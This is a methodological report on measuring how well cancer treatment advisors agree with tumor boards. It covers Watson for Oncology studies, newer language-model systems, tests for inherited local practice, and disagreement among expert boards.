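*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the program's recommendations with those of Manipal's tumor board for 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. IBM had announced 90% in 2016, before the full study appeared. Three of the 11 authors worked for IBM's Watson Health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM Research.

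The board had made its recommendations between 2014 and 2016, in the ordinary course of care. In 2016 two senior oncology fellows entered each patient's details from the records into the program. They did not know what the board had discussed, according to Healio's *IBM Watson for Oncology platform highly concordant with physician recommendations* (2016). A case counted as a match if the program rated the board's choice "recommended" or "for consideration". In this first comparison, the program matched the board in 73% of cases, or 46% if only "recommended" counted.

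The researchers then returned the disputed cases to the board for a blinded second review, to allow for changes in treatments and guidelines since 2014. After this review, concordance was 93%, made up of 62% "recommended" and 31% "for consideration". The board reconsidered about 172 cases, and about 127 of them became matches. An earlier conference version had somewhat fewer changes. Hagen, in *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*, reported that the board had changed its decision in 63% of the cases it reviewed, or 100 patients.

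One explanation for the rise is newer evidence. The first comparison set decisions from as early as 2014 against a program with 2016 knowledge, so any recommendation the board could not have known about counted as a disagreement. If the board later reached the program's conclusion using the newer evidence, without seeing the program's answer, the agreement was real. It would also suggest that an up-to-date program could have helped in 2014, had one existed.

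The other explanation is that the researchers changed how they measured agreement. They sent only the disputed cases back to the board, so, as Coiera points out, the agreement rate could stay the same or rise, but it could not fall. By 2016 the board may also have changed its mind about some of the roughly 466 cases that matched at first, this time away from the program's advice, but the researchers did not ask it to review those cases again.

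Consider a hypothetical board whose choices match the program's at random 73% of the time, in every kind of case, and which learns nothing between meetings. If it reconsidered only the 27% of cases in dispute, it would match the program in 73% of those. Disagreement would fall to 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%, and concordance would rise to 93%, the same as the Manipal result. If the board reconsidered every case, concordance would still be 73%.

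Real boards don't choose at random, so this can't explain the whole rise, but they sometimes decide similar cases differently, which probably explains part of it. Coiera accepts only the first figure, 73%, which seems too strict because it penalizes the program for giving current advice. A complete second review would have brought the rate back down to 73% only if the board had abandoned the program's advice in 127 of the cases where the two had agreed. The true rate for 2016 probably lay between 73% and 93%. The researchers could have estimated it by mixing a random sample of the agreed cases in with the disputed ones, which would also have kept the board from guessing that every case it saw was disputed.

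The early subgroup figures belong to the first comparison, although they were also reported beside a higher overall rate. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* gave 90% agreement overall, with nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had, but two groups that make up the whole can't both fall below the average. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* attached the subgroup figures to the earlier comparison. They fit there, since 80% and 45% average to its overall rate of 73% if a fifth of the patients had metastatic disease.

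Within that comparison, the program matched the board in 68% of triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs act on, but in only 35% of cancers listed as HER2-negative, which lack one of them. Somashekhar thought this unsurprising because triple-negative cancer has fewer treatments. That explanation is reasonable, but having fewer options also makes matches by chance more likely. In the final analysis, done after the second review, receptor status made no significant difference to agreement.

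Concordance was lower in every other age group than among patients under 45, except for those aged 55 to 64. Coiera suspected that the doctors were holding back aggressive treatment from older patients with other illnesses, and that the program did not take this into account. Concordance was also lower for patients with stage I or IV cancer than for those with stage II or III. Coiera advised caution with all the subgroup results because the researchers had not designed the study to test them and had relatively few stage I patients.

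Several of Coiera's other objections concern what the 93% measured. The study left out four rare types of breast cancer because IBM had not trained the program on them. The main paper gave no example of the data entered or the advice returned. The two fellows had to find the relevant facts in each record and decide how to code them, which may have been the hard part of the task. The researchers did not report whether both would have coded the same patient in the same way, which a kappa could have shown. Somashekhar and colleagues concluded that the program might help hospitals with few breast cancer experts. Coiera replied that nobody had yet shown how often its advice changed a doctor's decision, or whether patients did better when it did.

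### Rates across 26 studies

Watson for Oncology's agreement with clinicians at other hospitals varied so much that no single rate describes it. The July 2026 systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 59 studies of cancer treatment advisors, 26 of them on Watson, and reports agreement rates for Watson from 23.2% to 95.83%.

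The lowest figure in this range comes from *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2018), which studied 95 South Korean patients with a common type of breast cancer. The researchers first ran the program without the result of a gene test that helps identify patients who can skip chemotherapy, and it identified only 21.4% of those patients. The share rose to 80% when they added the test result, so the low rate was mostly due to missing information.

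The highest figure comes from a Chinese study that found agreement in 23 of 24 ovarian cancer patients. With so few patients, a true rate of 80% would not be surprising. The same study found agreement in only 5 of 42 stomach cancer patients (11.9%), which is below the review's stated minimum. The review's range runs from one study's total to another study's best subgroup. The whole-study totals in its tables range from 23.2% to 93%, with Manipal the highest.

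The studies also counted matches differently. One Chinese lung cancer study reported 85.2% agreement and one liver cancer study 72%, but counting only matches with a "recommended" treatment reverses the order, with 34.5% for lung cancer and 67% for liver cancer. Some studies compared the program's advice with a tumor board's decision, and others with the treatment the patient had received. Differences in drug access, insurance and guidelines account for much of the remaining variation.

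The review's quality ratings are of little use in sorting these results. The review used a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests and rated the Manipal study "high", at 86%, despite that study's one-sided second review.

Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis reports an overall agreement rate of 81.52% (1,473 matches among 1,807 patients), counting "for consideration" treatments as matches. That rate appears to be an error, because the paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 matches, or 84.2%. The rate was 52.74% when only "recommended" treatments counted as matches, a definition that allowed the researchers to include a ninth study, for 2,463 patients in all.

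The larger problem is that two studies led by Somashekhar supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 patients, so the pooled rate reflects one group's results more than results worldwide. The meta-analysis also used Manipal's breast cancer figures from after the second review. Using the figures from the first comparison instead would lower the pooled rate by seven percentage points, to about 77%. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) later pooled 18 studies, most of them on Watson for Oncology, and found 72.7% agreement for stages I and II and 73.4% for stages III and IV.

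Some of the simplest systems agreed with clinicians most often. The July 2026 review lists EasyOncology, a decision-tree program for prostate cancer that matched a German tumor board in 99% of 1,873 cases. Such programs and tumor boards both apply written guidelines, so they should usually agree when a guideline covers the patient. High agreement therefore mostly confirms that the board followed the guidelines too. In 92% of the colorectal cancer cases where Oncoguide, a similar Dutch program, disagreed with a board, the guidelines had no recommendation for the patient.

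### Language models at the tumor board

The July 2026 review found 15 studies that tested language models for tumor boards, and all of them used a board's decision as the reference standard. Ten of the studies had 30 patients or fewer. In a study of ten patients, one changed verdict shifts the agreement rate by ten percentage points. Results for the same model also varied with the set-up. In three studies of 20 breast cancer cases each, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 50%, between 35% and 50%, and 83%. Some of the studies averaged experts' ratings on a five-point scale instead of counting matches, and those averages are not comparable with the percentage of cases that matched.

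The review's search ended in February 2025. Two studies from 2026 use newer models and better designs, but agreement is still their main measure.

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the written cases of 30 patients at a German hospital who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer. The model had the relevant guidelines but no access to the web. It assessed each case three times, on different days, and the researchers used the majority answer. A surgical oncologist had worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient, and the researchers scored both the model and the hospital's tumor board against those recommendations.

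The model and the board each followed the guidelines fully in 21 of the 30 cases. Both did so in 17 cases, the board alone in four, the model alone in four, and neither in five. Comparing the model only with the board would have hidden this pattern, including the four cases in which only the model followed the guidelines. But Krollmann and colleagues caution that a board may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, such as the patient's frailty, and that these reasons may not have been recorded in the written case.

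The study also reported Cohen's kappa, on the grounds that with so many possible treatments, chance agreement was close to zero and kappa would nearly equal the plain percentage. The two are identical in every row of its table, so kappa made no correction for chance. The argument holds if patients are spread over many treatments, but it is weaker where the choice is between chemotherapy and watchful follow-up, as it was for some of these patients. A more practical concern is that the model's three answers fully agreed in only 61 of 90 comparisons across three sets of guidelines, so its concordance with anyone depends partly on when a doctor asks.

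*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes HemaGuide, a more elaborate system for blood cancers. It combines a language model with guideline flowcharts, literature searches and a memory of more than 2,000 cases from the tumor boards at Heidelberg University Hospital. When a patient doesn't fit a flowchart, HemaGuide looks up similar past cases and uses the board's decisions as examples to follow, so the hospital's own choices directly influence the advice.

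Concordance was useful for testing how the system worked. The language model alone matched the board in none of 15 cases, and the full system matched it in 13. Flowcharts alone were enough for every standard case but for only 20% of the advanced ones, most of which also needed the case memory and the literature. Because the patients and the reference standard stayed the same, the differences show what each part contributed to reproducing the board's decisions.

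The researchers then ran a one-month silent trial at Heidelberg, in which the system gave its recommendation the day before each meeting and the board decided without seeing it. This avoids the main weakness of the Manipal study, because nobody reopened the board's decisions after comparing them with the system's recommendations. HemaGuide matched the board in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%) at Heidelberg and in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%) at a second hospital, in Munich. The similar rates suggest that the system had little advantage at Heidelberg, although both are German university hospitals with access to much the same treatments.

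These rates also depend on how the researchers counted. They scored each recommendation out of 10, with up to 4 points for the drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment and 4 for adapting it to the patient, and called 8 or more a match. A recommendation could earn only 2 of the 4 drug points and still count as a match. They also excluded 150 Munich cases and 28 of the 92 from the silent trial. Counting every excluded case as a failure would lower the rates to 64% in Munich and 58% in Heidelberg. That would be too harsh, because many of the excluded Munich cases lacked basic diagnostic information and a few had no complete board decision to compare with. Still, ordinary practice also includes patients with incomplete records. The kappas, 0.93 for Munich and 0.80 for the silent trial, measure how well two hematologists agreed when scoring the recommendations, not how well the system agreed with the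 board.

Zoller and colleagues then classified the mismatches. In 57% of those in Munich, HemaGuide chose a different drug regimen from the board's, but its choice was still consistent with guidelines. Counting those cases as acceptable would raise the agreement rate there to about 92%. The researchers attribute these differences to normal variation between hospitals rather than clinical error.

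## How to detect local practice inside the advice

An advisor trained at one hospital may recommend treatments that are normal there but unusual, unaffordable or unwise elsewhere. In Munich, HemaGuide encountered this kind of variation between hospitals. A mismatch between an advisor's recommendations and a new hospital's decisions doesn't prove that the advisor has inherited local practice. The advice may simply be wrong, the new hospital may treat different patients, or its doctors may have sensibly adapted to the drugs and money they have. An evaluator has to rule out these explanations before drawing that conclusion.

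### Four explanations for a mismatch

Advice is an error, rather than local practice, if the source institution's own doctors would also reject it. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* describes a patient with stage III lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson for Oncology recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so the patient's doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Doctors at the source institution in New York would presumably have done the same. The advice was wrong because the program did not account for the tuberculosis.

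Agreement rates can differ between hospitals because their patients differ, even if doctors everywhere treat the same kind of patient the same way. Mutations in the EGFR gene, which help determine whether certain targeted drugs will work, occur in about 15% of lung cancers in Europe and America and at least 50% in China, according to the same study. Suppose an advisor matches the doctors' choice for 90% of patients with a mutation and 70% of those without one at every hospital. Its agreement rate would be 73% at a Western hospital (0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 70%) and 80% at a Chinese one (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70%). Comparing only patients with the same mutation status removes this difference.

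No standard correction works for every characteristic. In the first comparison at Manipal, agreement was lower for metastatic breast cancer, but in the Chinese lung cancer study it was higher at stage IV (89%) than at stage III (42%). Oehring and colleagues compared early and late stages across 18 studies and reported an I² of 88%, meaning that about 88% of the variation between studies in the effect of stage was beyond what chance would produce.

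Doctors may also not follow advice they think is right. Korean researchers reported in a 2017 conference poster, mentioned by Scientific American, that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. A Korean doctor who prescribed something else might still have preferred the program's choice. An evaluator can find out by asking what the doctor would prescribe if both treatments were free. If the doctor would prescribe the program's choice, the evidence behind the advice may hold in Korea, but the advice assumes a budget that Korean patients don't have.

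A recommendation is most likely to be an inherited habit when the source institution's doctors would defend it and another hospital could follow it for similar patients, but no good evidence favors it over the local alternative. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), a study of 69 patients at Gachon Gil Medical Center in Incheon, provides a possible example. It describes FOLFIRI and FOLFOX, two drug combinations used for rectal cancer that has spread, as comparably effective, with mild side effects, yet Watson ranked FOLFIRI higher. The ranking may reflect a New York preference, but IBM kept the scoring method confidential.

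### Comparing hospitals and coding the reasons

The most direct test is to run the advisor at several hospitals and record the reason for each mismatch with local practice. If one hospital rejects advice that the others accept, that hospital probably has the unusual practice. If hospitals that agree with one another all reject the same advice, the source institution probably does.

Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson for Oncology on 31 virtual patients in 2017. Its oncologists fully agreed with the advice for about a third of them, partly agreed for another third, and considered the advice seriously flawed for the rest. The hospital then dropped the program. With so few cases, the true rate of full agreement could have been between about 19% and 50%.

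The Danish doctors objected to the program's American bias, but they themselves preferred Danish and Nordic research, which they trusted more because those countries have nationwide cancer registries. Even if they were right to, an advisor trained in Copenhagen would have learned that preference. If doctors in several other countries had answered the same 31 cases, comparing the answers could have shown whether Copenhagen or New York was unusual.

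Evaluators can start from an existing scheme to classify the reasons for mismatches. *Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches*, a 2019 review by Liang, Li and colleagues, with co-authors from IBM, covered 11 Chinese studies of the program. Nine gave reasons for mismatches. Seven mentioned restrictions on which drugs doctors could use, three mentioned different treatment protocols, and two mentioned the preferences of doctors or patients, including cost. These counts of studies don't show how many patients each reason affected.

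In *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) compared the program's top recommendation with the choice of Gachon Gil's tumor board for each of 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer, and classified the 38 cases where the two differed. Nineteen of the 38 patients had undergone successful surgery. For them, the program recommended either chemotherapy with radiation or a two-drug combination, while the board chose S-1, a drug that Korean doctors use routinely and American doctors do not. Another 11 mismatches concerned drug combinations for metastatic cancer. Of the remaining eight patients, three wanted to join a clinical trial, three refused an expensive drug that insurance did not cover, and two had complicated medical histories.

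By this count, insurance explains 3 of the 38 mismatches. According to the paper's discussion, national insurance also did not cover the combinations the program recommended for metastatic cancer. Including those 11 cases would raise the number to 14. The first count classifies them by the drugs involved, and the second by the likely reason for choosing those drugs. The data are also inconsistent, because the coding table describes all 11 cancers as HER2-positive while another table lists only five HER2-positive patients among the mismatches.

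A code such as "age" can be equally ambiguous, because either the doctors or the program might be more cautious with older patients. Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology*, studied 656 colon cancer patients at Gachon Gil. The program's top recommendation matched the treatment given to 63.8% of the younger patients but only 20.2% of those aged 70 or over. Coiera suspected that the doctors were more cautious at Manipal, but at Gachon Gil the program probably was, since Kim and colleagues found that it did not recommend oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage nerves, for patients over 70.

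*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reports that, in the colon cancer study, agreement for metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after Korean insurance began to pay for biologic drugs. Gachon Gil's doctors adopted the newer drugs, while the program kept putting older chemotherapy first. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a cause than doctors' later explanations, because the hospital and the type of cancer stayed the same. Other things may have changed over those years, though. All three Korean studies also come from one hospital, so they can't separate Korean practice from Gachon Gil's.

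Two Chinese lung cancer studies recalculated agreement as if the program had offered local treatments. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, found 121 matches among 165 patients. Another 28 patients had received icotinib or nedaplatin, which Chinese regulators had approved but American ones had not. When the researchers replaced these with similar drugs in the program, agreement rose from 73.3% to 90.3%. In the earlier study of 149 patients, agreement rose from 65.8% to 93.2%, but mainly for a different reason. Only 7 of its 51 mismatches came from local drugs. In 34, the Chinese doctors had given chemotherapy and radiation one after the other, while the program recommended giving them together.

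The doctors said that Chinese patients usually have weaker physiques than Western ones and often can't tolerate both treatments at once. The mismatch might therefore reflect a difference in patients, but it might also reflect a habit among Chinese doctors. The study can't settle this, because the team that chose the treatments supplied the reasons afterward, and the results don't compare how well patients tolerated each schedule. An evaluator could check whether the fittest patients also received the treatments one after the other. If they did, physique was probably not the whole reason.

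Evaluators can also mistake changes in treatment over time for differences between countries. Yao and colleagues entered patients treated between 2014 and 2018 into a May 2019 version of the program. Only five had received a treatment that this version rated "recommended", mainly because it favored immunotherapy drugs that were unavailable in China when the doctors chose treatments.

Even when mismatches are coded carefully, lack of access may explain fewer of them than doctors expect. The July 2026 review reports that in one Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, 40.5% of mismatches arose because China had not yet approved a class of drugs called CDK4/6 inhibitors. A slightly larger share, 43.2%, would remain whatever the drug supply, because the program recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the tumor board preferred a combination.

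Coding would be more reliable if evaluators fixed the categories in advance and two people applied them independently, without knowing which recommendation came from the program. Evaluators should also examine some of the matches, because a study that compared only drug names would count treatments with different doses as agreement. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center told STAT that Taiwan used the same guidelines as the United States but that doctors there often gave lower doses to limit side effects.

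### Doctors who once worked at the source institution

If an advisor has learned one hospital's habits, doctors who trained or worked there should agree with the advisor more often than doctors who didn't. Comparing the two groups at a single different hospital holds the patients, drugs and insurance constant, so the test isolates the effect of where the doctors trained or worked before.

The only available result is suggestive. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (2019), McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues asked three breast cancer specialists at a New Jersey hospital to choose treatments for real cases before seeing the program's advice. One of the three had practiced at Memorial Sloan Kettering until five years earlier. Her choice matched the program's top recommendation in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for her colleagues. The researchers raised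 the possibility of a "center effect" but noted that the difference was not statistically significant (P = .1). A gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if there were no real difference.

The three specialists made 223 judgments between them. The published percentages are consistent with, for example, 74 matches in 88 cases for the former Memorial Sloan Kettering doctor and 101 in 135 for her colleagues. With those counts, the true gap could range from about 1 percentage point in the colleagues' favor to 20 points in hers. The study therefore doesn't establish a center effect, but it gives little reason to dismiss one.

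A standard formula gives the number of judgments needed in each group to confirm a gap between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size. With rates of 84% and 75%, n = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0081, or about 312 judgments per group.

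These judgments must be independent, and those in New Jersey were not. The specialists reviewed many of the same patients, and seven of the 88 cases produced 16 of the 27 choices that the program rated "not recommended". Collecting all 312 judgments from one former employee would reflect that doctor's habits rather than the hospital's. If each doctor judges 30 cases and 5% of the variation in matching comes from lasting differences between doctors, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. Each group then needs about 765 judgments from 26 doctors instead of 312 judgments. Few hospitals outside New York employ 26 former Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists, so the test would need many hospitals.

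Even a confirmed gap may not come from local practice. Doctors who have worked at a leading cancer center might match a good advisor because they know the evidence better. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by sorting cases by the strength of the evidence. Better knowledge should produce a gap where the trial evidence is clear, while shared habit should produce one mainly where it is not, as with the bladder cancer patients whose treatments the New York doctors struggled to color.

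### Guidelines as a yardstick

Another test compares how well published guidelines predict a hospital's decisions with how well a model trained on the hospital's past cases does. If the model predicts them much better, the hospital is following a consistent pattern that the guidelines do not contain.

Lin, Pokorny and colleagues (2016), in *Computational prediction of multidisciplinary team decision-making for adjuvant breast cancer drug therapies*, compared a Sydney tumor board's decisions with two sets of guidelines, one from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) and one from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American body. They collected the board's decisions on 1,065 breast cancer cases from 2007 to 2015. All the patients had undergone surgery, and the board had to decide whether they should also have chemotherapy, hormone therapy or trastuzumab, a drug for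 HER2-positive cancer. For each treatment, the researchers recorded whether the board recommended it, advised against it or left it for discussion with the patient, then worked out what each set of guidelines would have recommended. The table shows how often each pair agreed.

| | Board and ESMO | Board and NCCN | ESMO and NCCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 57% | 47% | 30% |
| Hormone therapy | 85% | 84% | 92% |
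| Trastuzumab | 96% | 96% | 98% |

The guidelines predicted the board's decisions about as well as a trained model did for hormone therapy and trastuzumab, but less well for chemotherapy. On cases held back from training, the best model identified 93% of the patients for whom the board recommended chemotherapy or left it open, and excluded 89% of the others. The ESMO guidelines identified 55% and excluded 78%. The NCCN guidelines identified 97% but excluded only 12%, because they allowed chemotherapy for nearly everyone.

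Lin and colleagues suggest that the board departed from the guidelines because of patients' wishes and local resources. These probably played some part, but the model had no direct information about either. It relied on recorded facts such as age and the tumor's characteristics, so much of the gap must come from how the board weighed those facts, or from circumstances that go along with them. A separate analysis found that each additional year of age reduced the odds of a chemotherapy recommendation by 14%, other recorded factors being equal, which compounds to a reduction of nearly four-fifths over ten years. The test can detect a pattern like this, but it can't show whether the board had a habit of sparing older women chemotherapy or the older women were frailer or less willing to have it.

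The result also depends on which guideline is used for comparison. The two guidelines agreed on chemotherapy in only 30% of cases, less often than either agreed with the board, so almost any hospital would look unusual compared with at least one of them. Some of the disagreement was about wording, because the researchers treated the NCCN's "consider" as equivalent to the board's "for discussion". The trained model was also better placed than the guidelines to match the board, because it had learned from the board's own decisions and the guidelines were written for general use.

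An evaluator can apply the same test to an advisor by predicting its recommendations instead of a board's decisions. Even a simple comparison with guidelines is useful. At Gachon Gil, Kim and colleagues found that the board's choices for colorectal cancer followed the NCCN guidelines in 97.1% of cases, and the program's in 92.8% or 88.4% (the paper gives both figures). Yet the board chose the program's top recommendation in only 46.4% of cases. Since both sets of choices mostly stayed within the guidelines, they must have differed mainly in which permitted treatment came first. Any New York preference would be in that ranking, where a check for guideline compliance would miss it.

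*Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer* (Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that the program differed from American guidelines as well as from foreign practice. Ten Chinese oncologists advised on 1,977 patients without seeing the program's recommendations. The oncologists followed the American NCCN guidelines in 96% of cases and the program did in 82%, so its departures can't be explained by American practice in general. According to the July 2026 review, the clinicians attributed 33% of the mismatches to the program's inconsistency with those guidelines, 48% to their own differing judgment, and 19% to treatments that were missing from the program or unavailable in China. Some of the departures may have been errors, and in others the New York doctors may have been ahead of the guidelines.

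Grading how closely a program agrees with guidelines gives more useful detail than a yes-or-no comparison. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch plan for testing Watson for Oncology on colon cancer, proposes listing every possible treatment and scoring the program's rating of each one against the national guideline, from −2 to +2. This would distinguish a program that ranks two acceptable drugs differently from one that recommends a treatment the guideline rules out.

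### Matched models from two hospitals

Lin and colleagues proposed using models like theirs to compare decisions between cancer centers. A developer with access to two hospitals' records could do this by training one model on each hospital's decisions, using the same method, list of patient attributes and number of cases. The developer would then run both models on the same test patients, so patient mix couldn't directly cause their recommendations to differ.

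Two models trained on different samples of patients will sometimes disagree by chance, even if the same doctors made all the decisions. To measure this, the developer draws two random samples, with replacement, from one hospital's records, trains a model on each, and counts how often the two models disagree. If models from different hospitals disagree on 18% of test patients and the two from the same hospital disagree on 8%, chance in sampling does not explain the remaining 10 percentage points.

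Simple subtraction slightly underestimates the difference when the decision is yes or no, because a chance error sometimes hides a real disagreement. Let b be the disagreement between hospitals, w the disagreement within one hospital, and d the share of patients for whom the hospitals' underlying rules differ. If chance errors are independent and equally common in both models, the models disagree in a share w of the cases where the rules agree, and a share 1 − w of the cases where they differ. Therefore

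b = (1 − d)w + d(1 − w), so d = (b − w) ÷ (1 − 2w).

With b = 0.18 and w = 0.08, d is about 0.12, so the hospitals follow different rules for roughly 12% of the test patients.

Those rules may differ for good reasons. If one hospital's patients are frailer in ways its records omit, its model will learn to recommend gentler treatment, even for test patients who are not frail. Each model is also unreliable for kinds of patients its hospital seldom sees, so the test set should include only kinds that both hospitals see often. Resampling accounts for chance variation in which patients arrived, but not for a change of staff or guidelines during the period the records cover. The result also doesn't show which hospital is right, since one may have adopted a better treatment sooner.

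Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial advisor without its training data. An easier version may be possible for a system like HemaGuide, which looks up a hospital's past decisions as examples. The developers could replace Heidelberg's cases with Munich's, keep everything else the same, and see which recommendations change.

Radiotherapy researchers have studied the same problem at the level of individual doctors. Before treatment, a radiation oncologist draws outlines on a scan around the target to irradiate and the organs to protect. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) attributes differences between doctors' outlines to ambiguous boundaries and individual contouring style. These differences matter most where the scan is least informative. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring*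 (2026) notes that automatic outlines have larger boundary errors for targets than for organs, partly because doctors disagree about the targets. After prostate surgery, the target is not visible on the scan, so the doctor must judge where cancer cells may remain.

*PSA-Net* (2021) presents a network that accounts for the physician's style when outlining this invisible target. *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021) uses deep learning to simulate how such differences in style affect the radiation dose. If a model can imitate several doctors, an evaluator can have it outline the same scan in each doctor's style and measure the differences. A model trained on all the outlines together would blend the styles, and its users couldn't tell whose style had influenced it most. But "style" may include good judgment. A doctor who treats the riskiest cancers may draw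 wider targets because those patients need them, and a model could wrongly apply that width to everyone.

### Changing details that should not matter

An evaluator without access to the training data can still change one medically irrelevant detail in a test case and check whether the advice changes. For a language model, the detail might be the hospital's name at the top of the notes, American or British spelling, or the order in which the notes list the patient's other illnesses. Everything relevant to treatment stays the same, so a change in the advice must come from the edited detail or from chance.

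A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the evaluator also needs to submit each case twice without editing it. Suppose the advice changes in 30 of 200 cases when the evaluator changes the hospital's name, and in 22 of 200 when nothing changes. The name then accounts for at most a few percentage points, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Deciding which details are irrelevant takes medical judgment, because some only seem irrelevant. A patient's country affects which drugs doctors can prescribe and how common EGFR mutations are. Living far from a radiation machine was a good reason for the invented patient in her seventies to decline radiation, even though distance has no bearing on the biology of breast cancer. An advisor would be right to adapt its advice to such facts.

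The test also misses any habit that the advisor applies to everyone. An advisor that gives New York's preferred treatment to every patient, wherever they live, will pass. To find such a habit, the evaluator should also change details that ought to matter. If the notes add that the patient lives two hours from the nearest machine, or that her insurance does not cover the recommended drug, and the advice stays the same without comment, the advisor is probably assuming the source institution's circumstances.

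Some systems never receive details such as a patient's income or insurance. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* describes "Brilliant Doctor", a decision support system from the Chinese company Baidu. Physicians who used it attributed its inadequate recommendations partly to this missing information. An evaluator would need to add the information to such a system before testing whether it changes the advice.

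### Localization

IBM told STAT that hospitals could customize Watson for Oncology to reflect local practices, drugs and budgets. Several of the Korean and Chinese studies recommended this, which would certainly have raised agreement but might not have improved the advice. Doctors at Bumrungrad, who had added their own treatments to the program, complained that it then told them what they already knew. Their objection applies to any localized advisor, and a high agreement rate after localization shows only that the customization worked.

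The complaint came from specialists, however, and other users may have more to gain. Lin and colleagues suggested that a model of an expert board could help smaller or remote hospitals and identify patients who should be referred. The Mongolian hospital without oncologists, for example, used Bumrungrad's modified version. That version combined New York's preferences with Bangkok's amendments, so an evaluator there would have had to look for local practice from both cities.

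Correcting the advice for local facts makes it more usable. These facts include whether regulators have approved a drug, whether insurance covers it and how far patients live from a machine. A preferred treatment schedule, however, is a judgment that the hospital may want to have challenged. For the 149 Chinese lung cancer patients, adding the local drugs alone would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 70.5%. Most of the rise to 93.2% depended on also accepting the hospital's practice of giving chemotherapy and radiation one after the other.

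Keeping the sources of advice separate would make such choices easier to see. For radiotherapy, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* proposes storing guidelines in an external knowledge base that developers can update, instead of hiding them in a model's learned parameters. A treatment advisor built this way could apply the Chinese hospital's drug list and still show the hospital's schedule alongside the recommendation to give both treatments together. The doctors could then ask which of their patients were fit enough to receive both at once.

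## When qualified experts disagree about the right answer

Hospitals can disagree about a treatment even when they follow the same guidelines and consider the same patient. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent five patients' records and scans to the tumor boards of 21 specialist centers, 20 in Germany and one in Austria. All five patients had a soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat, that had not spread. The researchers assumed every patient was fit and wanted the fullest possible treatment, so frailty and personal wishes were unlikely to explain any differences in the boards' recommendations.

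The researchers calculated the share of boards that recommended the most popular plan for each patient, and the median was 33.3%. For a 69-year-old man with a tumor around the artery behind his knee, the share was about 9%, meaning that no more than two boards recommended the same plan. The median rose to 47.6% when the researchers ignored heat treatment and whether drugs or radiation came before or after surgery. Yet the boards rated their own internal agreement at 9.5 out of 10 on average. An evaluator who consulted only one board would have received a nearly unanimous answer and might have mistaken it for the established one.

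Five cases are few, and they may have been unusually hard. Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the disagreement, though, because the group included 20 of the 21 sarcoma centers that the German Cancer Society had certified. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* reviews similar studies of lung cancer. Boards in those studies differed most over intermediate cases, such as those where it was unclear whether a surgeon could remove the whole tumor.

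### Slips, leanings and open questions

Experts may disagree because one of them has made a slip, a mistake they would correct on review, such as overlooking a test result. One expert may also have a leaning, a steady tendency to recommend, say, chemotherapy more often than colleagues do for the same patients. Or the evidence may leave the question open, so that careful experts can defend different answers. The case of the invented patient in her seventies is an open question because radiation would make a recurrence less likely but would not lengthen her life. In this report, the ground truth is contested only when the question is open.

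An evaluator can look for slips by giving experts some of the same cases again a few weeks later. Comparing the experts' recommendations across many shared cases exposes leanings. To find open questions, the evaluator can show experts one another's reasons and ask them to decide again. Most slips should then disappear, and any remaining disagreement is probably a difference of judgment. But a persuasive senior colleague can also make a real difference of judgment disappear.

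*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met rubric criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how strict they were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That share includes both slips and real differences of judgment, which can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice.

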